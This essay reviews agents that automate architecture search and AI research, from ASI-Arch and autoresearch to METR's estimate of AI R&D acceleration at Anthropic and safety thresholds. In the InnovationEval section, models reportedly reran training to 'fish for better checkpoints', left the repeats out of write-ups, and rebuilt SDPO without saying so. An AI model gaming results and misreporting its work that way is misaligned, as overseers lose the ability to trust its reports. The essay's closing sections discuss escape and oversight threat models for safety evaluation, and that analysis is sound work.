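ASI-Arch, which Yixiu Liu and colleagues released in July 2025, used agents to search for architectures that replace the Transformer's attention with something that needs less computation. The agents ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours (about 830 GPU-days), and the team reported 106 new designs as state of the art. Part of each candidate's score was another language model's opinion of the design, which makes the score harder to interpret than a measured error. The 106 designs also need to be tested in other groups' code, because Narang and colleagues found in 2021 that most human improvements to the Transformer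 disappear there.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reduced the agent's work to a short loop in a public repository called autoresearch:

1. The language model receives the best training script so far and a record of earlier experiments.
2. It rewrites the script. It may change the architecture, the optimizer, the hyperparameters or the training loop, but not the file that prepares the data.
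3. The software runs the new script for exactly five minutes on one GPU and measures the trained network's error on held-back text.
4. If the error is lower than before, the new script replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays.

The network is a small language model with about 50 million weights. Its score is the number of bits it would need, on average, to encode each byte of the text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p_i$$

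Here $B$ is the length of the text in bytes, $N$ is the number of words or word fragments in it, and $p_i$ is the probability the network gave to the $i$-th one in the text. A lower score is better, as with perplexity. People chose the network, the data, the score and the time limit, so the loop automates only the search for a better script. The five-minute limit puts slow-learning designs at a disadvantage, as successive halving does.

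*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared this loop with random search and well-established optimizers, a comparison early NAS papers had rarely made. Frank Hutter, one of the team's leaders, had helped develop Auto-WEKA and had an obvious interest in the older methods. The team extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script automatically, chose a range for each by hand, and gave every method 24 hours of training time and three random seeds.

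The table shows the average and standard deviation of the best scores from the three runs. TPE is a form of Bayesian optimization. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell curve over the settings and moves the curve towards the better candidates. Qwen3.5-27B is a medium-sized open-weight language model.

| Method | Can change | Bits per byte | Runs that ran out of memory |
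|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting script | – | 0.991 | – |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any of the code | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
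| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

These small differences matter because a 1% lower loss can save nearly a fifth of the training computation, according to scaling-law estimates for language models.

When the agent could change only the 14 settings, it did worse than random search. It made small adjustments around the starting values and hardly improved on them. Letting it edit the code helped a lot, and the agent with Claude Opus 4.6 performed about as well as TPE. Ferreira and colleagues wrote that it still fell short, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the standard deviation, so three runs are too few to tell which is better. The agents had an advantage because the 24 hours did not include the time the language model took to write its proposals, but the classical methods also benefited from sensible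 ranges set by people. Much stronger models than the ones in this test were available by late 2026.

More than half of the random candidates crashed because their networks did not fit in memory. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid such candidates, which probably accounts for much of their lead over random search.

The best average came from a combination that Ferreira and colleagues named Centaur. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of trials the software shows CMA-ES's proposal and current bell curve to a language model, which may change the proposal. In one run, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. CMA-ES starts without this information. But the language model was a poor replacement for the optimizer. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, close to the starting score.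 Centaur's lead over TPE is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive for a single task.

### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) examined whether agents choose architectures or mostly adjust training settings. For 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed networks that classify dashcam videos by whether they show a collision. In each network, a large pretrained model with fixed weights, called the backbone, turns the frames into features, and a smaller encoder learns to interpret the sequence. The agents saw a leaderboard and recent failures, and each proposed three to five configurations at a time. An automatic sweep then added variants with other hyperparameters.

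The agents worked from a menu. It had six backbones, five encoders, four ways of pooling the results, three loss functions and 300 combinations of training settings:

$$6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 300 = 108{,}000$$

The search also included some continuous settings, such as the learning rate. The system completed 10,469 experiments in 3,227 GPU-hours, about 134 GPU-days. It could run so many because each one trained only the encoder, which took three to ten minutes.

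Li's main result is that architecture explained 94% of the variance in the scores. This is the ratio

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

where each group contains the experiments with one combination of backbone and encoder. The ratio depends on how many experiments each group has. When Li drew ten experiments from each group, it fell to 50%. Among the experiments with the best backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. Most of the effect therefore came from picking V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta had already trained, over models trained on still images.

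The 94% also measures how much the choice of architecture matters in this search space, not how well the agents chose. On a second set of collision videos, architecture explained 75% of the variance across 31 experiments in which Li drew all the configurations at random, without an agent.

A comparison with random search is more informative about the agents. The table shows the best average precision (1 is perfect) reached after a given number of experiments.

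| Where the candidates came from | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the whole menu | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |
| The agents, in the order they ran | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| The agents' experiments, in random order | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| The agents' experiments, in an order chosen by TPE | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

After 50 experiments the agents were 0.02 ahead of random search, but they had a large head start. Li began counting after the last of several bug fixes, when the agents had already seen the results of thousands of experiments, while random search started with none. The last two rows show that once the agents had assembled a good set of candidates, random choice was enough to find a strong one, much as it had been in the hand-designed spaces of 2019. These rows are not evidence against the agents, because a shuffled order can put their latest and best ideas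 among the first 50. Li did not run TPE on the whole menu, so the study has a random baseline but no tuned one.

The paper also reports scores on two incompatible scales. Its headline score, for the best network of the whole campaign, is 0.9245, but the agents reach 0.985 in the table after only 50 experiments. Li labels both as validation scores, yet a running best cannot exceed the overall best on the same scale. The 0.9245 may come from the test videos, since it is the last entry in a log of fixes that begins with a contaminated test set. Either way, the gap of 0.02 is meaningful only within the table, and even there it is uncertain because the validation set had just 177 videos and each figure is the best of many attempts.

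Much of the progress recorded in that log came from repairs. Between 25 and 27 February, Li fixed four bugs, and the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925. The software had been testing on leaked data, ignoring the choice of loss function, ignoring the choice of pooling, and handling videos differently in testing and training. The agents could fix crashes, and 52 of their 64 attempts worked the first time, but these bugs caused no crashes. Until a person found the problem, the agents kept proposing loss functions that the software never used. Li estimates that such errors affected about 8,975 experiments. That number plus the 3,003 run after the last fix exceeds the total of 10,469, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

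After the fixes, the agents proposed joining the features of three backbones, the only time they went beyond the options in the original design. The best of more than 50 variants ranked tenth.

### A language model writes the search space

AgentNAS, the system in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, gives the language model the job that people had always done in classical NAS. It works in three phases:

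1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments, inspects the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, along with their training settings. The software trains each one briefly and reports the scores. After at most 160 networks, it trains the eight best in full and keeps the winner as the seed.
2. The language model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, for example another kind of block for one stage of the network.
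3. Regularized evolution searches for the best combination of alternatives, again with at most 160 networks.

Twenty slots with eight alternatives each give $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, possible networks, roughly as many as in the DARTS space. In an early version, the language model made a slot for every operation, which gave up to $10^{90}$ networks, too many to search.

Across 17 tasks, including heart recordings, satellite data and chess positions, AgentNAS had the best result on 11 when compared with published methods. The seed alone already beat the published results on ten, so most of the success came from the language model's first design. Evolution added less. In ten repeated runs on each of six tasks, it clearly helped on three:

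| Task | Average error of the seed | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Images projected onto a sphere | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| Tiled CIFAR-10 images | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Predicting the result of a chess game | 36.6% | 34.6% |

On the other three tasks, the average error rose slightly. The largest improvement in the paper's main results, a drop in error from 45.1% to 38.7% on the sphere task, came from a single run that turned out to be one of the luckiest of the ten.

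Because random search matched evolution within these spaces, the space mattered more than the search strategy. On the tiled images, random search reached an error of 11.3% after trying 160 networks from the space the language model had written. In einspace, a much wider space built from basic operations, random search had reached an error of 69.1% after trying 1,000 networks. The training settings account for some of this difference. When the researchers retrained their final network for that task with einspace's settings, its error rose from 8.5% to 18.0%, which was still less than half the lowest error that evolutionary search had reached in einspace.

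Writing a good search space required a fairly capable model. Some of the alternatives written by the open-weight Qwen3.6 were defective, and evolution made the network worse on five of the six tasks. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes wrote a space with no worthwhile alternatives. On a fluid-flow task, all its alternatives for the most important layers kept the same basic operation, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 included a different operation, which evolution selected.

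### Ten weeks with one agent

Classical NAS and AgentNAS both separate proposing candidates from selecting them. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave a single agent every step, from forming a hypothesis to interpreting the result. Its task was to improve an image network that uses attention only between channels (the different features the network computes), never between positions in the picture. Most published recipes assume attention between positions. The agent ran one experiment at a time and kept a change only if it improved the score, as in autoresearch. It tested more than 100 ideas over ten weeks and used about 100 GPU-days.

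Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. Of that 26.9-point gain, 21.4 points came from the first idea, adding a feedforward layer to each attention block. Standard Transformers already have this layer, so the agent mainly repaired a weak starting point. The network also grew from 1.7 to 5.8 million weights. With longer training, accuracy reached 97.25%, only slightly above the 97.03% average for random networks in the DARTS space, though the agent worked under a much stricter constraint.

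A long plateau followed the early successes. Six of 29 consecutive ideas helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The agent kept adjusting settings without detecting that this had stopped working. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to the literature, explicitly allowed it to change the code, and told it to base its ideas on published work. The share of ideas that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and more of the ideas succeeded than during the plateau. Because they made all these changes at once, it is unclear which helped.

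The rule for accepting changes probably caused part of the trouble. A search that keeps one network and accepts only immediate improvements cannot return to an older design or combine two changes that hurt separately but help together. AmoebaNet's algorithm kept 100 networks at once and did not have this problem. But the rule does not explain why, after bold ideas failed, the agent kept to cautious ones even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. In the last phase, the agent wrote in its notes that it needed a completely different kind of operation, then proposed one more variation on the same block.

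The agent also had trouble with changes of scale, just as earlier searches had with their proxy tasks. Mixing pairs of training pictures and softening their labels had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, but both techniques raised it on CIFAR-100 with a larger network. The agent tested them again only after people told it to retune. On ImageNet, 18 further ideas raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%.

Safdar and Saadeldin listed every human intervention, which makes their study unusually easy to judge. People wrote the research brief, decided when to move to a harder dataset, pointed out a plateau and eventually suggested five example directions, all of which the agent tried in some form. The study did not compare the agent with random search, a tuned optimizer or a human researcher on the same budget, so nobody can tell how much of the result required a language model.

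### The AI Scientist and peer review

In all these studies, software could test whether one network was better than another. Agents are strongest on such tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several in which agents beat human experts, including optimizing language models about the size of GPT-2. But much research starts without a score to improve, and someone has to decide which question to ask and what evidence would answer it.

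Sakana AI's AI Scientist, first released in 2024, attempted the whole research process, from generating ideas to running experiments and writing papers. Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, helped develop it. In 2025 the second version produced three papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

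This showed that a machine-written paper could pass as workshop research, but it is weak evidence of how good the system was. If each paper had a 30% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 66% of the time, by the same arithmetic that applies to random search. Reviewing is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They add that papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes.

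People also did more of the work than the name suggests. They chose the research area and selected which outputs to show, according to Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026). Fujimura's own system also lets the agent formulate the question. In five runs, it produced five complete papers without human help on the research, and Fujimura reported all of them. AI reviewers placed them at or near workshop level, but AI review is a weaker test than expert review. People still supplied the general area in one or two sentences, and during development, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the papers' topics.

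### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a harder test than a workshop, with better-informed reviewers. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent and asked the original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, to grade the agent's paper. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional money for GPUs.

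The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality was a lesser problem, with scores of 3 and 2 out of 4, and the agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and gave up too early. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They spent less than half of their language-model budget.

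The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback over dozens of rounds, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The human graders later made many of the same criticisms. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats to the text rather than running better experiments.

The study is small, with only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool to test whether the software around the model had caused the problems, and saw nearly all the same ones. The study judged the papers against the standard of a good human paper and had no random or tuned baseline.

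### InnovationEval: inventing a training method

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines an open-ended task with a measurable result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. An agent has to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model, and the method should improve on a strong baseline as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) did. SDPO is a recent human invention that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 attempted the task without internet access and had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or 125 GPU-days.

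On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. The method also seems to have been copied from techniques Sol had learned in training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one came out well, which made their results look better than they were. The records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. As with early NAS papers, which had a similar weakness, someone has to rerun the method and count all the attempts, and this work offsets some of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

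While Epoch AI was finishing the study, two newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so for them the task was closer to implementing a known idea than inventing one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not acknowledge in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and implementing them are still bottlenecks, though they think these models did far better than any would have a year earlier.

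## What the modest payoff shows about automating one step of research

Architecture search took over part of a researcher's job, but there is no sign that it made machine learning research as a whole much faster. The simplest explanation is that the rest of a project took as long as before. If so, research agents will also bring modest gains until they can do nearly all of the work. But the gains from architecture search may have been small for other reasons, some of which do not apply to today's AI.

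### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose a step takes a share $f$ of the work and becomes $s$ times faster. The other steps still take $1-f$ and the faster one now takes $f/s$, so the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If people spend 20 days of a 100-day project choosing the architecture and training settings, a search that does this 100 times faster cuts those 20 days to a fifth of a day. The project then takes 80.2 days, so it is about 1.25 times as fast. An instantaneous search would save only another fifth of a day.

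Nobody measured $f$, the automated step's share of project time, for machine learning projects in those years. Thomas's list of more than 30 steps suggests a low value, while Dean's remark that researchers spent much of their time tuning suggests a higher one. Automating a single step can double the speed of a project only if that step took at least half the time.

The possible gain rises steeply as more of the work is automated. If the automated work runs 100 times faster ($s = 100$), the whole process can run about 2 times faster when half the work is automated, 9 times at 90% and 50 times at 99%. Small gains from automating one step are therefore a poor guide to the gains from automating the last few.

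### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law measures how much faster a project reaches the same result, but automating a step may also improve the result. Primer, for example, matched a strengthened Transformer using half as much training computation. If researchers spend 40% of a project waiting for training runs, a design that halves the wait makes the project 1.25 times as fast. That equals the gain from the 100-fold faster search, and everyone who adopts the design benefits without running a search.

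People also reorganise their work when one step becomes cheap. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, modelled this for programmers using a standard formula from economics. If researchers divide their time in the best way before and after the change, their output grows by a factor of

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time the step used to take and $g$ is how much faster it has become. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how well extra output from one kind of work can make up for a shortage of the other. At $\sigma = 0$ it cannot do so at all, and the formula turns into Amdahl's law. At $\sigma = 1$ it becomes $g^\beta$. For a step that took a fifth of the time and is now 100 times faster, the answer depends heavily on this one number:

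| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Gain in total output |
|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 20.8 |

For architecture search, $\sigma$ was probably low. When Yang and colleagues drew networks at random, testing 214 instead of eight raised accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Testing more networks could not make up for a badly chosen dataset.

Coding may be different. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time on code. If their other work were a strict bottleneck ($\sigma = 0$), they would have reason to write at most twice as much code, so the eightfold increase rules out that case in this model. For values of $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 2, researchers' output in the model rises by a factor of 2.75 to 2.91.

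The weak point is the assumption that the extra code is worth as much as the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task, although that figure is very uncertain. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after adjusting for this and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. People also use AI to write programs they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

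The third omission is the computation that the automated step uses. If a search delays other experiments by a share $c$ of the original project time, the gain becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s+c}$$

In the 100-day example, a 10-day delay cuts the gain from 1.25 to 1.11, and one of just under 20 days eliminates it. Zoph and Le's search occupied 800 graphics processors for at least three weeks. Google could spare them, but at a university the same search would have stopped nearly all other computing work.

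Computation also limits what faster researchers can achieve, because they need it to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research and development is proportional to $\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$. If compute stays fixed, a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' output speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling the pace requires about a 3.5-fold gain.

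### Other explanations for the modest payoff

Applied to research, Amdahl's law is about speed, but NAS papers mostly reported the accuracy of networks. A small gain in accuracy does not show that the other steps were slowing research. The search may have found little to improve.

If people had already filled the search space with good designs, random search should do nearly as well as guided search, and the gap should grow in wider spaces. Both predictions held, the second in tests by Bender and colleagues. The abundance of good designs therefore explains much of why guided search barely beat random search. It does not explain why, in the widest space Bender and colleagues tried, guided search beat the best known design by only a tenth of a point.

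Benchmark saturation is a good explanation for the modest payoff on CIFAR-10, where error rates were already below 3%, but it doesn't explain the results on Penn Treebank, where the record perplexity fell by another eight points in the two years after Zoph and Le's search. At the end of that period, a human-designed model held the record.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable scores directly by giving ENAS true accuracies instead of scores from shared weights. ENAS went from usually losing to the best of ten random draws to usually beating it, so bad scores had clearly badly impaired the search. But the best network in the same table was only 0.66 points more accurate than the one found by a random search of 2,000 networks, so even a perfect search could have gained little over random search.

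The last possible explanation is that the searches had the wrong goal. People fixed the dataset and the measure of success, and the searches could not change them. Pretraining and human feedback, which mattered more in those years, changed what models learned from and what they learned to do. A perfect search for a CIFAR-10 classifier would not have led to pretraining or human feedback. This explanation fits the history well, but no experiment isolates it, because no search of that period could set its own objective. Even AutoML-Zero, which searched for the learning algorithm itself, optimized a fixed score.

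A crowded search space and poor scoring of candidates account for most of the disappointing comparisons with random search. The narrow step and fixed goal better explain why the searches did not transform the field. Working out which of those two mattered more would require records of how long whole projects took with and without automated search, and nobody seems to have kept any.

### Does the record carry over to research agents?

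People who take this history as a warning have a good argument. Software has optimized given scores for decades, and random search often does it well without any understanding. Optimizing a score doesn't show that an agent can decide what to measure, notice that a measurement is broken, or recognize which result matters. The agents in Li's dashcam study overlooked bugs that corrupted their scores, and those Owen and Bye tested fell far short of a human invention. In April 2026 Anthropic itself described its acceleration as concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment", in a passage Kwa quotes. A better score also isn't self-improvement unless the improved system is better at making the next improvement.

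The opposing argument is that architecture search had handicaps that general agents lack. Zoph and Le's controller started without knowledge and could choose only from a preset list of options, while an agent built on a language model can draw on the literature and change any part of the code. Such an agent can also work on many steps in a project, so the share $f$ is much larger. A better language model also makes a better agent, so one improvement can help produce the next.

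How much the old record should count depends on how surprising it would have been if AI research were easy to automate with general systems. A narrow search would probably have disappointed anyway. Suppose the chance of a modest payoff was 90% if automating AI research is hard and 80% if it is easy. Someone who began undecided should then put the probability that it is hard at

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.8} \approx 53\%$$

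The two percentages are invented, but the shift stays small as long as they are close together. NAS is therefore weak evidence about how much agents can do. It is more useful as a guide to what to check, because agents still depend on small proxy tasks and on goals set by people. Recent studies have found problems with both.

Experts disagree about how far the automation will go. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the question in July 2025. According to its January 2026 report, *When AI Builds AI*, some observers expect fully automated AI research and a rapid acceleration, while others see AI as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already use. The participants did not agree on whether progress was more likely to speed up or level off, but they considered a dramatic acceleration plausible enough to warrant preparation.

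New data may not settle the matter either, because people on each side start from different assumptions about how research works. Suppose AI triples the speed of half the work. If the other half is a strict bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law, total output grows by a factor of 1.5. If $\sigma = 1$, it grows by 1.73. Surveys and code counts are far too rough to distinguish these two results. Once AI makes that half of the work 100 times faster, the two assumptions give factors of 2 and 10, but by then the acceleration has already happened. CSET therefore warns that an extreme scenario may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and calls for better access to companies' data.

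### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Outsiders got some of that access in 2026. From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

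The figure of two is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the estimate is weakest as evidence about the kind of research that agents have found hardest. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. As for independence, METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

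Even so, the estimate is hard to square with the idea that AI is automating one narrow step. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Amdahl's law also works backwards. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, that share would have to be at least

$$f \ge 1 - \frac{1}{1.7} \approx 0.41$$

This is twice the one-fifth share assumed for architecture and tuning in the 100-day example. The true share could be lower if AI also improves the results, which Amdahl's law ignores, but it would be higher if AI's part still takes time.

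Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be getting much more than a twofold boost. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods, and AI research mainly speeds up the methods. If training compute accounted for 40% of the old progress and keeps growing at the same pace, methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double total progress. Cotra's own range is two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because the easier improvements run out sooner at the higher pace, Cotra guesses that labour is currently sped up about ten times.

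Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which seems to agree, but such reports deserve caution. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

The other question is whether a bottleneck lies ahead. METR found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the assessment that bears most directly on Amdahl's law. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless moved their forecasts a long way. They now think that AI researchers that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive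 model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026 below 4%.

### What an inability argument has to show

An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it is not capable of causing a particular harm. For automated AI research, the history of NAS suggests that such arguments should consider four capabilities separately: tuning settings, searching a space that people have defined, defining the space, and choosing the question.

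A system that fails at one step of research may still do well at others. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, the same language model lost to random search when it could only tune settings, but beat random search when it could edit the code. An evaluator who tested only tuning would have missed the second result. Human researchers also lose to Bayesian optimization at tuning, even though they invented it. Nor does success at one step imply success at another, since random search tunes well but cannot define a search space.

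A system can also use outside tools to make up for skills it lacks. An agent that tunes badly can install a free tuning library, and Ferreira and colleagues got their best average score by pairing a language model with an older optimizer. A test meant to show that a system can't do something should therefore give it the tools, computation and time it would have in practice.

Which capability has to be absent depends on the harm. Suppose the fear is that a model will escape and improve itself without people. It would then need every essential capability, and reliable evidence that it cannot choose a worthwhile question might be enough, provided nobody else chooses for it. But if the fear is that AI development will outpace the people overseeing it, those people can supply the missing capability themselves. Suppose choosing questions and judging results takes 20% of the work, AI is useless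 at it, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. Amdahl's law gives

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

A model could fail every test of independent research and still more than triple the pace.

METR made a similar objection to an inability argument from Anthropic, which argued in February 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It also relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports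 that the model had automated any key field.

Later evaluations covered more than one kind of capability. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly, which has a fixed score much like those in NAS, and another tested conceptual reasoning. METR asked both whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. Testing a model on tasks cannot answer the second question, which requires data from inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such data, including the share of R&D that AI performs.

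### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats replacing researchers and accelerating research as separate ways of reaching the same threshold, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. An argument that a model is incapable, based on what agents fail to do, addresses only the first route.

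The second route was hard to judge even with inside data. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. A safety case that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2 has almost no margin for error. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

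On 10 November, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A few days earlier, Cotra had gone further and interpreted METR's results as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold based on observed progress.

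Relying on expectations can give earlier warning than benchmarks, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted material from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models.
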